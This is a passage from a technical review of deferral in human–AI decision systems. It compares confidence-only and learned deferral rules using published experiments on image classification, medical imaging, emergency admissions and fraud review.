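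Jitkrittum and colleagues also consider cases whose label is drawn at random from L classes. The classifier and the reviewer are each right with probability 1/L, so a review gains nothing, but confidence-only deferral sends these cases first because the classifier's confidence is low. Suppose a batch includes 100 unreadable images, on which the classifier and the reviewer are each right half the time, and 200 hard images, on which the classifier is right 70% of the time and the reviewer 90%. With 150 reviews, confidence-only deferral uses 100 on the unreadable images and gains 10 right answers from the other 50. Skipping the unreadable images would gain 30. With 300 reviews, both rules send all 200 hard images and gain the same number of right answers.

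A second, lower confidence threshold, below which the classifier keeps the case, would avoid this waste. But it could be dangerous in a hospital, where the right response to an unreadable image may be to take another one. Accuracy on the original image does not measure the benefit of retaking it. Also, if the recorded labels are wrong but the reviewer is right, the reviewer's measured accuracy will be too low, and a learned rule will withhold cases that the reviewer would have decided well.

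**Extra information.** Suppose a radiologist can consult patients' notes, which settle the diagnosis with probability q. Otherwise, the radiologist is exactly as accurate as the classifier. Then

m(x) = q + (1 − q)s(x),

and the reviewer advantage is q(1 − s(x)). If q is the same for every patient, the slope is 1 − q, so confidence gives the right order for any q above zero. The notes help most where the image is least clear.

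Ranking cases by confidence can put them in the wrong order if useful notes are rarer for patients with unclear images. For example, an image with s = 0.60 and q = 0.1 has an advantage of 0.04, while one with s = 0.80 and q = 0.5 has an advantage of 0.10.

If the reviewer and the classifier rely on mostly the same information, q is close to zero and review adds little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines overlapping information when a person sees an AI's output before deciding. It assumes that people neglect the overlap and so count some evidence twice. If the overlap is severe, the AI's output adds little and double counting can make the person less accurate, so it is best to rely on the AI alone whenever it is more accurate than the person. With moderate overlap, relying on the AI alone is best only if it is more accurate than the person by some margin.

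### When reviewer errors cannot be predicted

A learned rule can use only error patterns that are detectable before review. Some errors come from interruptions or lapses of attention and are unrelated to the image. If no information available to the rule predicts the reviewer's errors, its best estimate of m(x) is the reviewer's average accuracy. The rule then compares s(x) with a constant, which is confidence-only deferral. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that an estimate of the second model's accuracy is useful only if its average squared error is smaller than that of using the mean accuracy.

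Learned deferral may also fail to improve on confidence when the reviewer's errors are only partly predictable. Suppose a learned rule predicts whether a case belongs to the half that the specialist is good at, but is right only 75% of the time. The specialist's accuracy is then 0.75 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 95% on the cases that the rule assigns to the specialism, and 85% on the others. The classifier is also right 95% of the time on the 600 most certain cases, where all the potential gain was, so the rule adds nothing. With a rule that is right 90% of the time, 400 reviews give 931.25 correct decisions, compared with 930 for confidence alone and 936.25 for perfect recognition.

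Jitkrittum and colleagues describe another case where learning a rule is unlikely to help. If the larger model's probabilities are the true ones, its chance of being right is the highest true class probability, which the small model is already trained to estimate. If the small model estimates it well, a rule fitted to its outputs has no new information to improve the estimate. The larger model's errors are then uneven and partly predictable, but the small model's confidence is the best available predictor of them.

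Where a learned rule could help, it still has to estimate the advantage accurately. As with Chow's rule, wrong decisions close to the threshold add little loss. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the average extra loss is at most twice the root-mean-square error of the estimated advantage. If that error is 5 percentage points, the bound is 100 right answers lost per 1,000 cases, while perfect knowledge of the specialist adds at most 15. The actual loss is usually much smaller, but the bound does not guarantee that the learned rule will beat confidence.

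Their experiments also showed overfitting. They trained the larger model mainly on images of dogs but included some others, which made it harder to predict where it would do better than the small model. One learned rule, a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units, did well on its training images but not on new ones.

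## Whether people err where classifiers are unsure

People tend to make more mistakes on the cases that classifiers find hard. Confidence-only deferral still sends the right cases first if people's accuracy falls more slowly than the classifier's as confidence drops. Data with real human answers are mixed on whether it does. People's accuracy fell much more slowly than the classifier's on everyday photographs, only slightly more slowly on photographs from automatic cameras, and faster on images with artificial noise. Most of the figures compare broad groups of cases, not narrow bands of confidence.

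### From easy photographs to hard ones

CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average reviewer by drawing one of these labels at random for each photograph, so m(x) is the share of people who labelled the photograph correctly. The simulated reviewer was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Accuracy varied more in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, where people averaged 86% overall and 74% on helmets, the worst category.

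These are differences between classes, not between levels of confidence. Mozannar and Sontag's test of a compare-confidence rule on CIFAR-10H allows a rough estimate of the latter. The classifier kept 79.5% of the photographs and was right on 96.1% of those. Given the joint accuracy, the reviewer must have been right on about 91% of the rest. If the classifier's overall accuracy was 90.5%, which an ordinary network reached elsewhere in the paper, it would have been right on only about 69% of the photographs it passed to the reviewer.

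The Serengeti photographs give a second estimate. Bondi and colleagues' classifier deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. It was right on 97.8% of those it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred. Participants who did not see its prediction were right on 66.3% of the deferred photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified. Weighting these two figures by the classifier's accuracy on deferred photographs gives the participants an overall accuracy of about 60% on them.

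| Photographs | Who decides | Accuracy on kept cases | Accuracy on deferred cases | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | People | 96% | 91% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10H | Classifier | 96% | about 69% | 27 |
| Serengeti | People | 96% (all photographs) | about 60% | 36 |
| Serengeti | Classifier | 98% | 58% | 40 |

People's accuracy fell about a fifth as fast as the classifier's on CIFAR-10H and about nine tenths as fast on the Serengeti photographs. Confidence correctly separates the deferred photographs from the rest in both datasets, but sending 100 deferred photographs to people removes about 22 errors on CIFAR-10H and only 2 on the Serengeti photographs.

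Both estimates have weaknesses. The compare-confidence rule also used a model of the reviewer, so it may have picked photographs that people find easy. In the Serengeti data, the 96% comes from the volunteers who first labelled the photographs, while the 60% comes from paid participants with a few minutes of training. The volunteers might have done better than the paid participants on the hard photographs, which would make the true fall smaller.

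### Images with added noise

For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues distorted each of 1,200 photographs, drawn from 16 classes, at four levels of noise. Their dataset, ImageNet-16H, has 28,997 answers from 145 people, at least six for each version of each photograph. People's accuracy fell as the noise increased. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reuses 80 of the images and shows the same effect within single photographs.

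Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, compared people with five classifiers at the lowest and highest noise levels. People were more accurate than the classifiers at the lowest level but less accurate than most of them at the highest, so people's accuracy must have fallen further than that of most of the classifiers.

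If one of these classifiers handled a mixture of clear and noisy images and was less confident on the noisy ones, confidence-only deferral would mostly send people the noisy images, on which the classifier is more accurate than they are. This advantage probably depends on training, because all five classifiers had been trained on noisy images. A classifier trained only on clear photographs might lose accuracy faster than people do, in which case the same threshold would work well.

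Noise level does not account for all the variation in difficulty. Steyvers's group fitted a statistical model that gives each person and classifier a hidden score for every possible label of an image. They then estimated how strongly these scores correlate, beyond what the true label explains. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people, about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers.

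With a correlation of 0.4, a classifier's score accounts for only about 16% of the variation in a person's score, so much of it remains among images on which the classifier is equally confident. Much of the remainder is common to different people. If the scores follow the bell curves that the model assumes, two people's scores still have a correlation of about 0.64 after allowing for the classifier's score:

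(0.7 − 0.4²) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.64.

People find some of the same images difficult, and the classifier's confidence does not reflect this. On some images, at least four of the five classifiers were right but at most one of the six people was. On others, all six people were right and confident, but at most one classifier was right. A learned rule could use these differences only if it can detect them from the image before review.

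Yáñez and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. Neuroscientists and three language models tried to tell the real abstract of a study from a version with altered results. Both groups were more accurate when they were more confident, but the models agreed more with one another than with the neuroscientists about which abstracts were hard. The models were versions of Llama 2, an older model, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

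### Doctors' errors image by image

Medical data with several readings per image allow a direct estimate of m(x). Raghu and colleagues had grades from many doctors for each photograph of the back of the eye, plus a reference grade that doctors agreed on after discussion. They estimated the doctors' chance of error as the share of individual grades that disagreed with the reference on whether the patient needed a specialist. The network gives only one answer per photograph, so they estimated its chance of error from how highly it ranked the photograph for referral.

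Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network about 4%. On about 5% of photographs, the doctors were less likely to err than the network. The network made no errors on the 35% of photographs where it was most certain, so doctors could not have improved on it there.

These results do not show whether doctors' accuracy falls more slowly than the network's as predictions become less certain. Sending doctors the photographs with the least certain predictions led to fewer errors than having either the network or the doctors grade every photograph, which suggests that doctors did better than the network on at least some of the uncertain ones. But part of the improvement may come from the extra grades that doctors had time to give those photographs.

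### Testing for information that the inputs lack

A reviewer may know something that the classifier's inputs do not contain, such as what a patient said in conversation. Comparing the reviewer's accuracy with the classifier's does not detect this, because a reviewer can have useful extra information and still make more mistakes. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that can detect such information even when the reviewer is less accurate than the classifier.

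The test pairs cases with identical inputs and swaps the expert's two answers in each pair with probability one half. It repeats this shuffle of the whole dataset many times. If the expert uses nothing relevant beyond the inputs, the original answers should match the outcomes no better than the shuffled ones. If they match better than nearly all the shuffled versions, the expert must have used something else. Formally, the test checks whether the expert's answer and the outcome are independent given the inputs.

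Alur's group applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The inputs were the nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, that make up the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. The expert's answer was the emergency physician's decision on whether to admit the patient. The outcome was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

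The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for the nine inputs. Swapping the physicians' two decisions in a pair can change the number of errors only if the physicians admitted just one of the patients and just one had a bad outcome, which was true of 44 pairs. In 42 of those, the physicians had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. If they had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, we would expect them to have done so in about 22 pairs, and the probability of 42 or more would be less than one in a billion.

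The extra information may include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which worsen bleeding but are not part of the score. A better algorithm with the same nine inputs could not recover this information, but one with access to more of the patient's record might.

Despite knowing more, the physicians were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only 42% had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have missed 27% of the serious cases, while the physicians missed 1%. A more cautious rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted about as many of the serious cases as the physicians did (98% compared with 99%) and sent home more of the patients who did not need admission (33% compared with 24%). The test therefore detects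 information that could improve decisions, but it does not show that m(x) is higher than s(x).

The test also assumes that the decision to admit a patient does not affect the outcome. Admission could make treatment more likely, which would make the physicians' decisions look better informed than they were. At these hospitals a different specialist decided on treatment, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

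### Information that does not change the decision

Images rarely match exactly, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group cases that a chosen set of algorithms cannot tell apart and check whether people's answers correlate with the correct ones within each group.

They applied this to 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms for detecting atelectasis, a collapse of part or all of a lung. They took the majority opinion of five radiologists as the truth, and three others acted as reviewers. All eight algorithms classified 148 of the images (29.6%) as showing a collapse. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had a collapse and 42 did not.

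| Who decides | Collapses found, of 106 | Healthy lungs cleared, of 42 | Right, of 148 | Chance of collapse after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 106 | 0 | 106 | – |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 49% |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 59% |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 47% |

A score that counts how many algorithms agree would be at its maximum for all 148 images, so confidence-only deferral using that score would never send them to review, even though the algorithms were wrong on 28% of them. All three radiologists could partly tell healthy lungs from collapsed ones in these images, which none of the algorithms did.

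Deferring these images would still have gained almost nothing. Two of the three radiologists would have made one fewer error than the algorithms, and the third would have made nine more. They cleared some healthy lungs but missed a similar or larger number of collapses, and missing a collapse is usually the worse mistake.

The reviewers' accuracy also differed greatly between patients with and without a collapsed lung, but a deferral rule could not have used that difference. The first radiologist was right on 84% of the collapsed lungs and 43% of the healthy ones. To send this radiologist only the images they read well, the rule would need the diagnosis in advance. Extra information in a reviewer's answers is therefore not the same as variation in m(x) that the system can predict from the image.

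Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, make the distinction between information and better decisions precise. Let b be the probability of disease according to the classifier and b′ the probability after also taking the reviewer's answer into account. The reviewer's answer is useful only if b and b′ fall on opposite sides of the threshold for action. The average improvement in the decision is

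E[V(b′)] − V(b),

where V is the expected reward of the best action at a given probability.

For the 148 images, b is 72%. A "no" from the first radiologist lowers the probability of a collapse to 49%, and a "yes" raises it to 79%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so a "no" only just changes the decision. If missing a collapse is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 17%, and neither answer changes the decision. A "no" from the second radiologist lowers the probability only to 59%, so that radiologist's answer doesn't change the decision even if both errors are equally bad.

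This calculation combines the reviewer's answer with the classifier's probability in the best possible way. Deferral replaces the classifier's answer with the reviewer's, which can never do better on average than the best combination and may do worse. Deferring a case therefore gains nothing if the best combination gains nothing on it.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with five radiologists and five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. The radiologists' answers were very informative, and taking them into account raised the probability assigned to the true diagnosis by a factor of about 1.5 (geometric mean). For each pair, the researchers then took the 10% of images where the radiologist disagreed most strongly with the classifier, and changed only the costs of errors.

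| Act if the probability of disease exceeds | Share of these disagreements that leave the best decision unchanged |
|---|---|
| One half | 11.2% |
| One sixth | 28.3% |
| Five sixths | 97.4% |

At the highest threshold, five sixths, 18 of the 25 pairs had no image on which the radiologist's answer changed the best decision. The classifier's probabilities were rarely close to that threshold, so even a strong disagreement seldom moved them across it. A hospital could therefore waste most of its review budget by sending radiologists the images on which they are most likely to disagree with the classifier.

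In both chest X-ray studies, the majority opinion of other radiologists served as the true diagnosis. A mistake that most radiologists share therefore counts as a right answer, which makes reviewers look more accurate than they are. The radiologists in the 2024 study saw only the image. In ordinary work they might also know the patient's history, which could make their advantage larger.

### How deferral changes the reviewer

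Like most researchers who study learned deferral, Mozannar and colleagues model the reviewer as a "fixed predictor". But installing a classifier changes which cases reviewers get and how they view them.

Most obviously, the cases people review after deferral are harder on average. People were right on about 96% of all Serengeti photographs but only about 60% of the deferred ones. A manager who used the overall figure would estimate the reviewers' error rate on deferred photographs at 4% instead of 40%, and would send too many photographs to review. This is a measurement error, because m(x) for any given photograph has not changed. Other effects of deferral can change m(x) itself.

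| Change for the reviewer | Likely effect on m(x) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases become more common | Up on positives, down on negatives | Experiments on visual search |
| A message that the classifier deferred | Up by 3.5 points for Serengeti participants, down for clinicians | Two experiments described earlier |
| Seeing the classifier's prediction | Up by 5.1 points if it is right, down by 8.7 if it is wrong | Serengeti experiment |
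| Long runs of hard cases | Down | Warnings about fatigue, not measurements |
| More time for each case | Up | Plausible, but not measured separately |

About 30% of Serengeti photographs contain an animal, compared with 46% of those the classifier deferred. A program that clears normal X-rays similarly raises the share of abnormal ones among those that remain, though sometimes only a little. In the Danish test of 2023, clearing 130 images would have raised that share from 72% to 78%. The change would be much larger in cancer screening, where nearly every examination is normal.

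People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If a classifier removes many of the normal images, abnormal ones become more common among the rest, so radiologists may miss a smaller share of them but raise false alarms on a larger share of the normal ones. Records from before the classifier was introduced would then understate radiologists' accuracy on abnormal images and overstate it on normal ones.

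A different mix of cases can also change a reviewer's average accuracy, even if the reviewer's behaviour stays the same. The emergency physicians admitted 99% of patients who had a bad outcome and sent home 24% of the rest. Because 42% of patients had a bad outcome, the physicians were right 55% of the time. If a program sent home enough low-risk patients to raise the share of bad outcomes among the remaining patients to 60%, the same physicians would be right 69% of the time on those patients.

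Whether showing a prediction helps depends on how often the classifier is right about deferred cases. Participants followed Bondi and colleagues' classifier more when they were less sure of their own answer. They already tended to agree with it on the photographs it had classified correctly, so correct predictions could help less than wrong ones could harm. If the gain of 5.1 points from correct predictions and the loss of 8.7 points from wrong ones stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only if the classifier were right on more than 63% of deferred cases, and it was right on 57.7%.

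These effect sizes may not carry over to other work. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the classifier had deferred, but the other effects differed slightly.

### What old records do to each rule

If deferral lowers a reviewer's accuracy by the same amount on every case, the reviewer's advantage over the classifier falls equally too, so the order of cases stays the same. Neither rule needs to change when the number of reviews is fixed. Otherwise, both rules send the reviewer too many cases until the operator corrects the estimate of the reviewer's accuracy.

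An uneven change can harm a learned rule more. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of the X-rays in each of two equally large groups. In the first group 80% of the images are abnormal, and in the second 20% are. Before deferral, the radiologist recognises 80% of abnormal images and 95% of normal ones. Once abnormal images become more common, the radiologist calls more images abnormal, and recognises 90% of abnormal images and 85% of normal ones.

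| Group | Radiologist's accuracy before deferral | Radiologist's accuracy after deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly abnormal | 83% | 89% |
| Mostly normal | 92% | 86% |
| Average | 87.5% | 87.5% |

A rule fitted to the old records sends the mostly normal group first, although the radiologist now has a larger advantage on the other group. If there is time to review only one group, this rule gains 6 correct answers per 100 reviews, while the best choice would gain 9. Confidence-only deferral cannot distinguish the groups, so it sends a random mixture and gains 7.5. Its threshold needs no adjustment, because the radiologist's average accuracy at that level of confidence has not changed. If the groups differed in size, that average would usually change, and the threshold would have to change too.

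An operator can check for such changes by measuring reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases once the system is in use, with true labels from someone other than the reviewer. The operator can also mix the sample of kept cases used to check the selective risk into the same queue, unmarked, to measure how well reviewers handle those cases under the new conditions.

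## Tests of confidence-only against learned deferral

Learned deferral usually makes fewer errors than confidence-only deferral when the reviewer is a simulated specialist, but the two have performed about equally well when the reviewer's answers come from real people. Most published tests simulate the reviewer, so they may overstate what an organisation would gain by modelling its own staff.

### Both methods on the same data

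Mozannar and colleagues ran confidence-only deferral and six learned methods on the same datasets. The table gives the joint accuracy of classifier and reviewer for confidence-only deferral, the compare-confidence rule and the paper's new joint loss. In the first row, the reviewer is a simulated specialist that is always right on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guesses on the rest. The other rows use human answers. Test-case counts are approximate, based on the 20% of each dataset that the researchers set aside for testing.

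| Task | Test cases | Confidence-only | Compare-confidence | New joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated specialist | 12,000 | 74.7% | 62.1% | 79.5% |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 200 | 67.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 2,000 | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech in tweets | 5,000 | 92.6% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet-16H, lowest noise | 240 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
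| ImageNet-16H, second-lowest noise | 240 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-16H, second-highest noise | 240 | 80.9% | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, highest noise | 240 | 75.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| X-rays, air around the lung | 800 | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 800 | 89.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% |

With the simulated specialist, the new loss beat confidence-only deferral by 4.8 percentage points. With human answers, it was ahead on four tasks and behind on five, with an average difference of less than 0.1 points. On hate speech and the three noisier versions of ImageNet-16H, confidence-only deferral scored higher than all six learned methods.

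Most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. In a test set of 240 photographs, a single photograph changes the score by 0.4 points. The researchers repeated each test on five random splits of the data, but they give no margins of error for these scores. The new loss has its largest lead, 1.4 points, on airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung that can be a sign of pneumonia). That lead amounts to about 11 images out of 800.

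The X-ray results may be weak evidence of how well the methods choose which cases to defer. Four of the six learned methods scored exactly 97.8% on air around the lung, which suggests that they learned the same simple policy, such as sending every image to the radiologist. On the two other chest conditions tested, no method beat the radiologists working alone, and the new method sent them every image.

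Confidence-only deferral used some reviewer data in this comparison. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest joint accuracy on a validation set, and calculating joint accuracy requires the reviewer's answers. In terms of Chow's rule, they estimated the rejection cost d from records. But they fitted only one number, using about 120 images for each version of ImageNet-16H, and the order in which cases went to review still did not depend on the reviewer. An operator who guessed the threshold could get lower joint accuracy.

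In Mozannar and colleagues' experiments, the compare-confidence rule did worse overall than confidence-only deferral, although they recommend trying it first because it often does well and, they say, outperforms confidence-only deferral. With human answers, it was ahead on three tasks, behind on six, and 0.3 points worse on average. With the simulated specialist, the kind of reviewer it should suit best, it was 12.6 points worse. Poor calibration may be the cause, because a threshold fitted to joint accuracy allows for an overconfident classifier, while the compare-confidence rule uses the classifier's confidence without correcting it.

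Learned deferral did much better on artificial data designed so that a simple classifier and a simple deferral rule could together make no errors. The reviewer was always right on one side of a straight boundary. The labels on that side were random relative to the classifier's inputs, so training on them only made the classifier worse elsewhere. The new loss scored 97.9%, compare-confidence 91.8% and confidence-only deferral 88.2%. Compare-confidence and confidence-only deferral both use an ordinary classifier, so roughly 3.6 points of the new loss's 9.7-point lead over confidence-only deferral come from choosing better cases to defer. Most of the other 6.1 points probably come from fitting the classifier around the reviewer.

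### Earlier tests with another "confidence" baseline

Most of the results in Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 tests compare two forms of learned deferral, because their main baseline, "Confidence", is the compare-confidence rule, which models the reviewer. Those results are therefore not evidence against confidence-only deferral. With simulated specialists, their joint network beat the baseline by an average of 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100. The lead was larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a specialist in five classes, the joint network scored 70.1%, while the baseline, which has to train two networks on those images instead of one, scored 62.3%.

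On CIFAR-10H, with human answers, the joint network scored 96.3% and the baseline 95.1%, about the same as the people alone (95.2%). But the joint network sent 48% of the photographs to people, while the baseline sent 21%. The extra reviews removed only about 0.04 errors each:

(96.29 − 95.09) / (79.48 − 51.67) ≈ 0.043,

where the bottom line is the difference in coverage. If a review costs more than 0.043 errors, the baseline's result is the better one. Accuracy alone therefore favours methods that use more of the reviewer's time.

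Mozannar and Sontag tested confidence-only deferral on chest X-rays, under the name "ModelConfidence". They simulated a radiologist whose accuracy depended on whether the image showed a medical support device, and scored each system by its AUROC for detecting a condition. When the radiologist was right on 70% of both kinds of image, compare-confidence and confidence-only deferral performed equally well, as the theory predicts for a constant error rate. When the two accuracies differed, compare-confidence did better than confidence-only deferral, and the joint network did better still.

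The joint network's best AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than that of compare-confidence, depending on the condition, when the radiologist was always right on one kind of image and right on 70% of the other. Its average lead over confidence-only deferral was about twice its average lead over compare-confidence. However, the joint network also beat both baselines by an average of 0.001 to 0.024 when the radiologist was equally accurate on all images. In that case the radiologist's errors had no pattern to learn, so part of the network's lead must have another source, perhaps a better classifier.

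Using AUROC as the measure also worked against confidence-only deferral. The conditions were uncommon, so the classifier was very confident whenever it called an image healthy, and confidence-only deferral never sent those images to review. Each confident miss among them lowered the AUROC sharply. Confidence-only deferral was the best method when measured by accuracy on the images the classifier kept. A hospital that cares more about misses than false alarms could rank images for review by expected loss, which still requires no model of the radiologist.

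### When deferral widens a gap between groups

Mozannar and Sontag also measured how deferral affected two groups of people, using a classifier that labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They used a language model to identify tweets in African-American English, and measured how much more often each system flagged harmless tweets in that dialect than other harmless tweets.

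The classifier alone had a gap of 0.226. A simulated reviewer who was right on 90% of tweets in both groups had a gap of 0.03. When the compare-confidence rule combined the two, the gap rose to 0.449.

A fair reviewer can widen the gap if the rule sends them the wrong tweets, and a confidence threshold could do that. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 45 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 22 of 100 other harmless tweets, and is confident about the 45 but not the 22. The 22 go to the reviewer, who wrongly flags one of them. The gap grows from 23 points to 44, although no tweet is treated worse than before.

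When the reviewer was less accurate on tweets outside African-American English, the combined gap was only 0.151, although the reviewer's own gap was larger, at 0.084. The rule may have sent this reviewer more of the tweets in that dialect. The joint network did not have a significantly smaller gap than compare-confidence, so modelling the reviewer better did not solve the problem. An organisation has to measure the whole system's errors in each group, because the separate figures for the classifier and the reviewer do not predict them.

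### Another network as the reviewer

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested their theory of when confidence is enough with a second network as the reviewer. In each test, they started with conditions under which confidence should work well and then made them less favorable.

- **Specialist:** The first network trained on all of ImageNet. The second trained on all the dog images, which cover 119 classes, and on a varying share of the others.
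- **Wrong labels:** Both networks trained on CIFAR-100 photographs, with random labels for 0, 10 or 25 of the 100 classes.
- **Rare classes:** Both networks trained on CIFAR-100 with 500 images of each common class and 50 of each rare one. The test images were spread evenly over the classes.

Under the starting conditions, confidence-only deferral did about as well as the learned rules. As the second network specialised more in dogs, the learned rules did better than confidence-only deferral, especially when only a few images could be deferred. When some labels were wrong, the learned rules did better over a wide range of deferral rates because they didn't defer images that neither network was likely to get right. When some classes were rare, the best learned rule accounted for the larger second network's better performance on them. The overfitting described earlier occurred in the dog test,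 when the second network had also been trained on 8% of the non-dog images.

Another test used a rule that compares both networks' confidence on every image. It gave significant gains when the second network was a dog specialist and little gain when it was a generalist. The rule is impractical in a cascade because it runs the compute-heavy second network on every image, but it shows how much a perfect forecast of that network's confidence would help.

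*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* reports similar tests from 2026 on CIFAR-100 and several sets of medical images, with 11 runs of each. The specialist networks trained on only a fifth of the images outside their specialism. All the methods performed similarly on clean data, but in the altered settings the paper's method consistently beat confidence-only deferral, which did extremely badly with a specialist in some kinds of skin lesion.

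One of the learned methods failed just as badly on the skin lesions. Another, the kind that overfitted in the dog test, did well on them, though its results varied more between runs than those of the paper's method. It failed on tissue images when the reviewer was a specialist, and may have overfitted again. So a rule that learns from the reviewer's record won't necessarily identify the reviewer's specialism. The paper's method was more reliable than its rivals across settings, although one of its two versions also lost accuracy on the tissue images.

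The tests with wrong labels and rare classes gave the learned rules a second advantage. In the 2026 paper, both networks trained on altered data, but the deferral rule trained on a separate clean set, and the test set was also clean. A learned rule could therefore learn where the first network's confidence was misleading, an advantage that does not depend on the second network. Confidence-only deferral did not use the clean set. A fairer comparison would use that set to recalibrate the first network's confidence, perhaps separately for each class, before applying confidence-only deferral. The specialist tests do not have this problem because the first network trained on clean data.

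### Choosing between several reviewers

An organisation that uses a classifier's confidence to decide which cases to defer can still use learned predictions to choose among several reviewers. Two studies from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, tested this on simulated bank account applications reviewed by simulated fraud analysts.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of assigning cases to 50 simulated analysts. In all three, a program scored each application for fraud. It declined the most suspicious 5%, sent the next most suspicious to analysts until they had no time left, and accepted the rest. The first method assigned cases to analysts at random. The other two predicted each analyst's chance of error on each case. One of these assigned each case in turn to the best analyst still available, while the other chose the best assignment for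 a whole batch together.

The table gives the average cost over four combinations of batch size and workload. A missed fraud costs 1 and a wrongly declined customer about 0.05. The program alone had a cost of 918.

| Analysts | Random assignment | Best analyst, case by case | Best assignment for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed team | 754 | 781 | 776 |
| Standard | 738 | 771 | 780 |
| Strongly swayed by the program's score | 815 | 888 | 796 |
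| Influenced by few features of a case | 759 | 758 | 742 |
| Biased against older applicants | 724 | 717 | 699 |

For the mixed and standard teams, random assignment was better than both methods that modelled the analysts. Alves and colleagues suggest that the records contained too few frauds to estimate which analysts would miss one. The models learned to avoid false alarms, but the analysts they chose also caught fewer frauds. For the other three teams, the batch method was best, possibly because those analysts' errors followed simpler patterns.

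All three methods used the program's score to choose cases for review, so the results do not show whether learned deferral would have chosen better cases. They do show that an organisation can do worse by matching cases to reviewers on the basis of poor predictions.

Absences also raised the average cost of the batch method. When analysts could review half of the applications, its cost for the mixed team was 767 with no analysts absent and 782 with half of them absent, even though the total workload was the same. The cost of random assignment rose less, from 751 to 757, because it does not rely on particular analysts.

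*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* addresses such changes with an algorithm that learns as it runs and defers only to reviewers who are present. Its feedback shows whether the chosen decision-maker was right, but not what the others would have answered. Under certain assumptions, the algorithm's total loss over T cases exceeds that of the best fixed linear rule by an amount that grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average excess per case therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

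Modelling the analysts gave better results in the second Feedzai study. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) simulated nine analysts, with about 2,900 past decisions each. Its system, DeCCaF, uses one model for the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn from habits that analysts share. It then looks for the way to assign a whole batch of cases that minimizes the expected cost of errors. An older learned method fits a separate model to each analyst and assigns cases one by one to fill their workloads.

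In the tests, an alert program first flagged suspicious applications. A classifier and the nine analysts then each decided about a tenth of the flagged cases. The table gives the cost per 100 flagged cases, counting a missed fraud as 1. The first column is the share of legitimate applications that the alert program flagged.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Random assignment | Older learned method | DeCCaF |
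|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every row, although its lead in the first row is too small to be meaningful. The older learned method was no better than random assignment in three of the six rows. DeCCaF's advantage over the older method could come from the shared model, the batch assignment or both, because the study changed both at once. The two methods were about equally good at ranking cases by an analyst's chance of being right, so the batch assignment may account for much of the difference.

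When false alarms carried the lowest penalty, neither method could rank the analysts' errors (AUROC below 0.5). DeCCaF still reduced the cost from 0.87 to 0.74 in one of those settings. Alves and colleagues point out that a system can also gain by choosing which cases the classifier decides, and the classifier's probabilities were reliable. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the classifier's confidence. The study did not include a method that gave the classifier its most confident cases and assigned the rest at random, so its results can't show how much of the gain came from modelling the analysts.

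### How far simulated specialists favour learned rules

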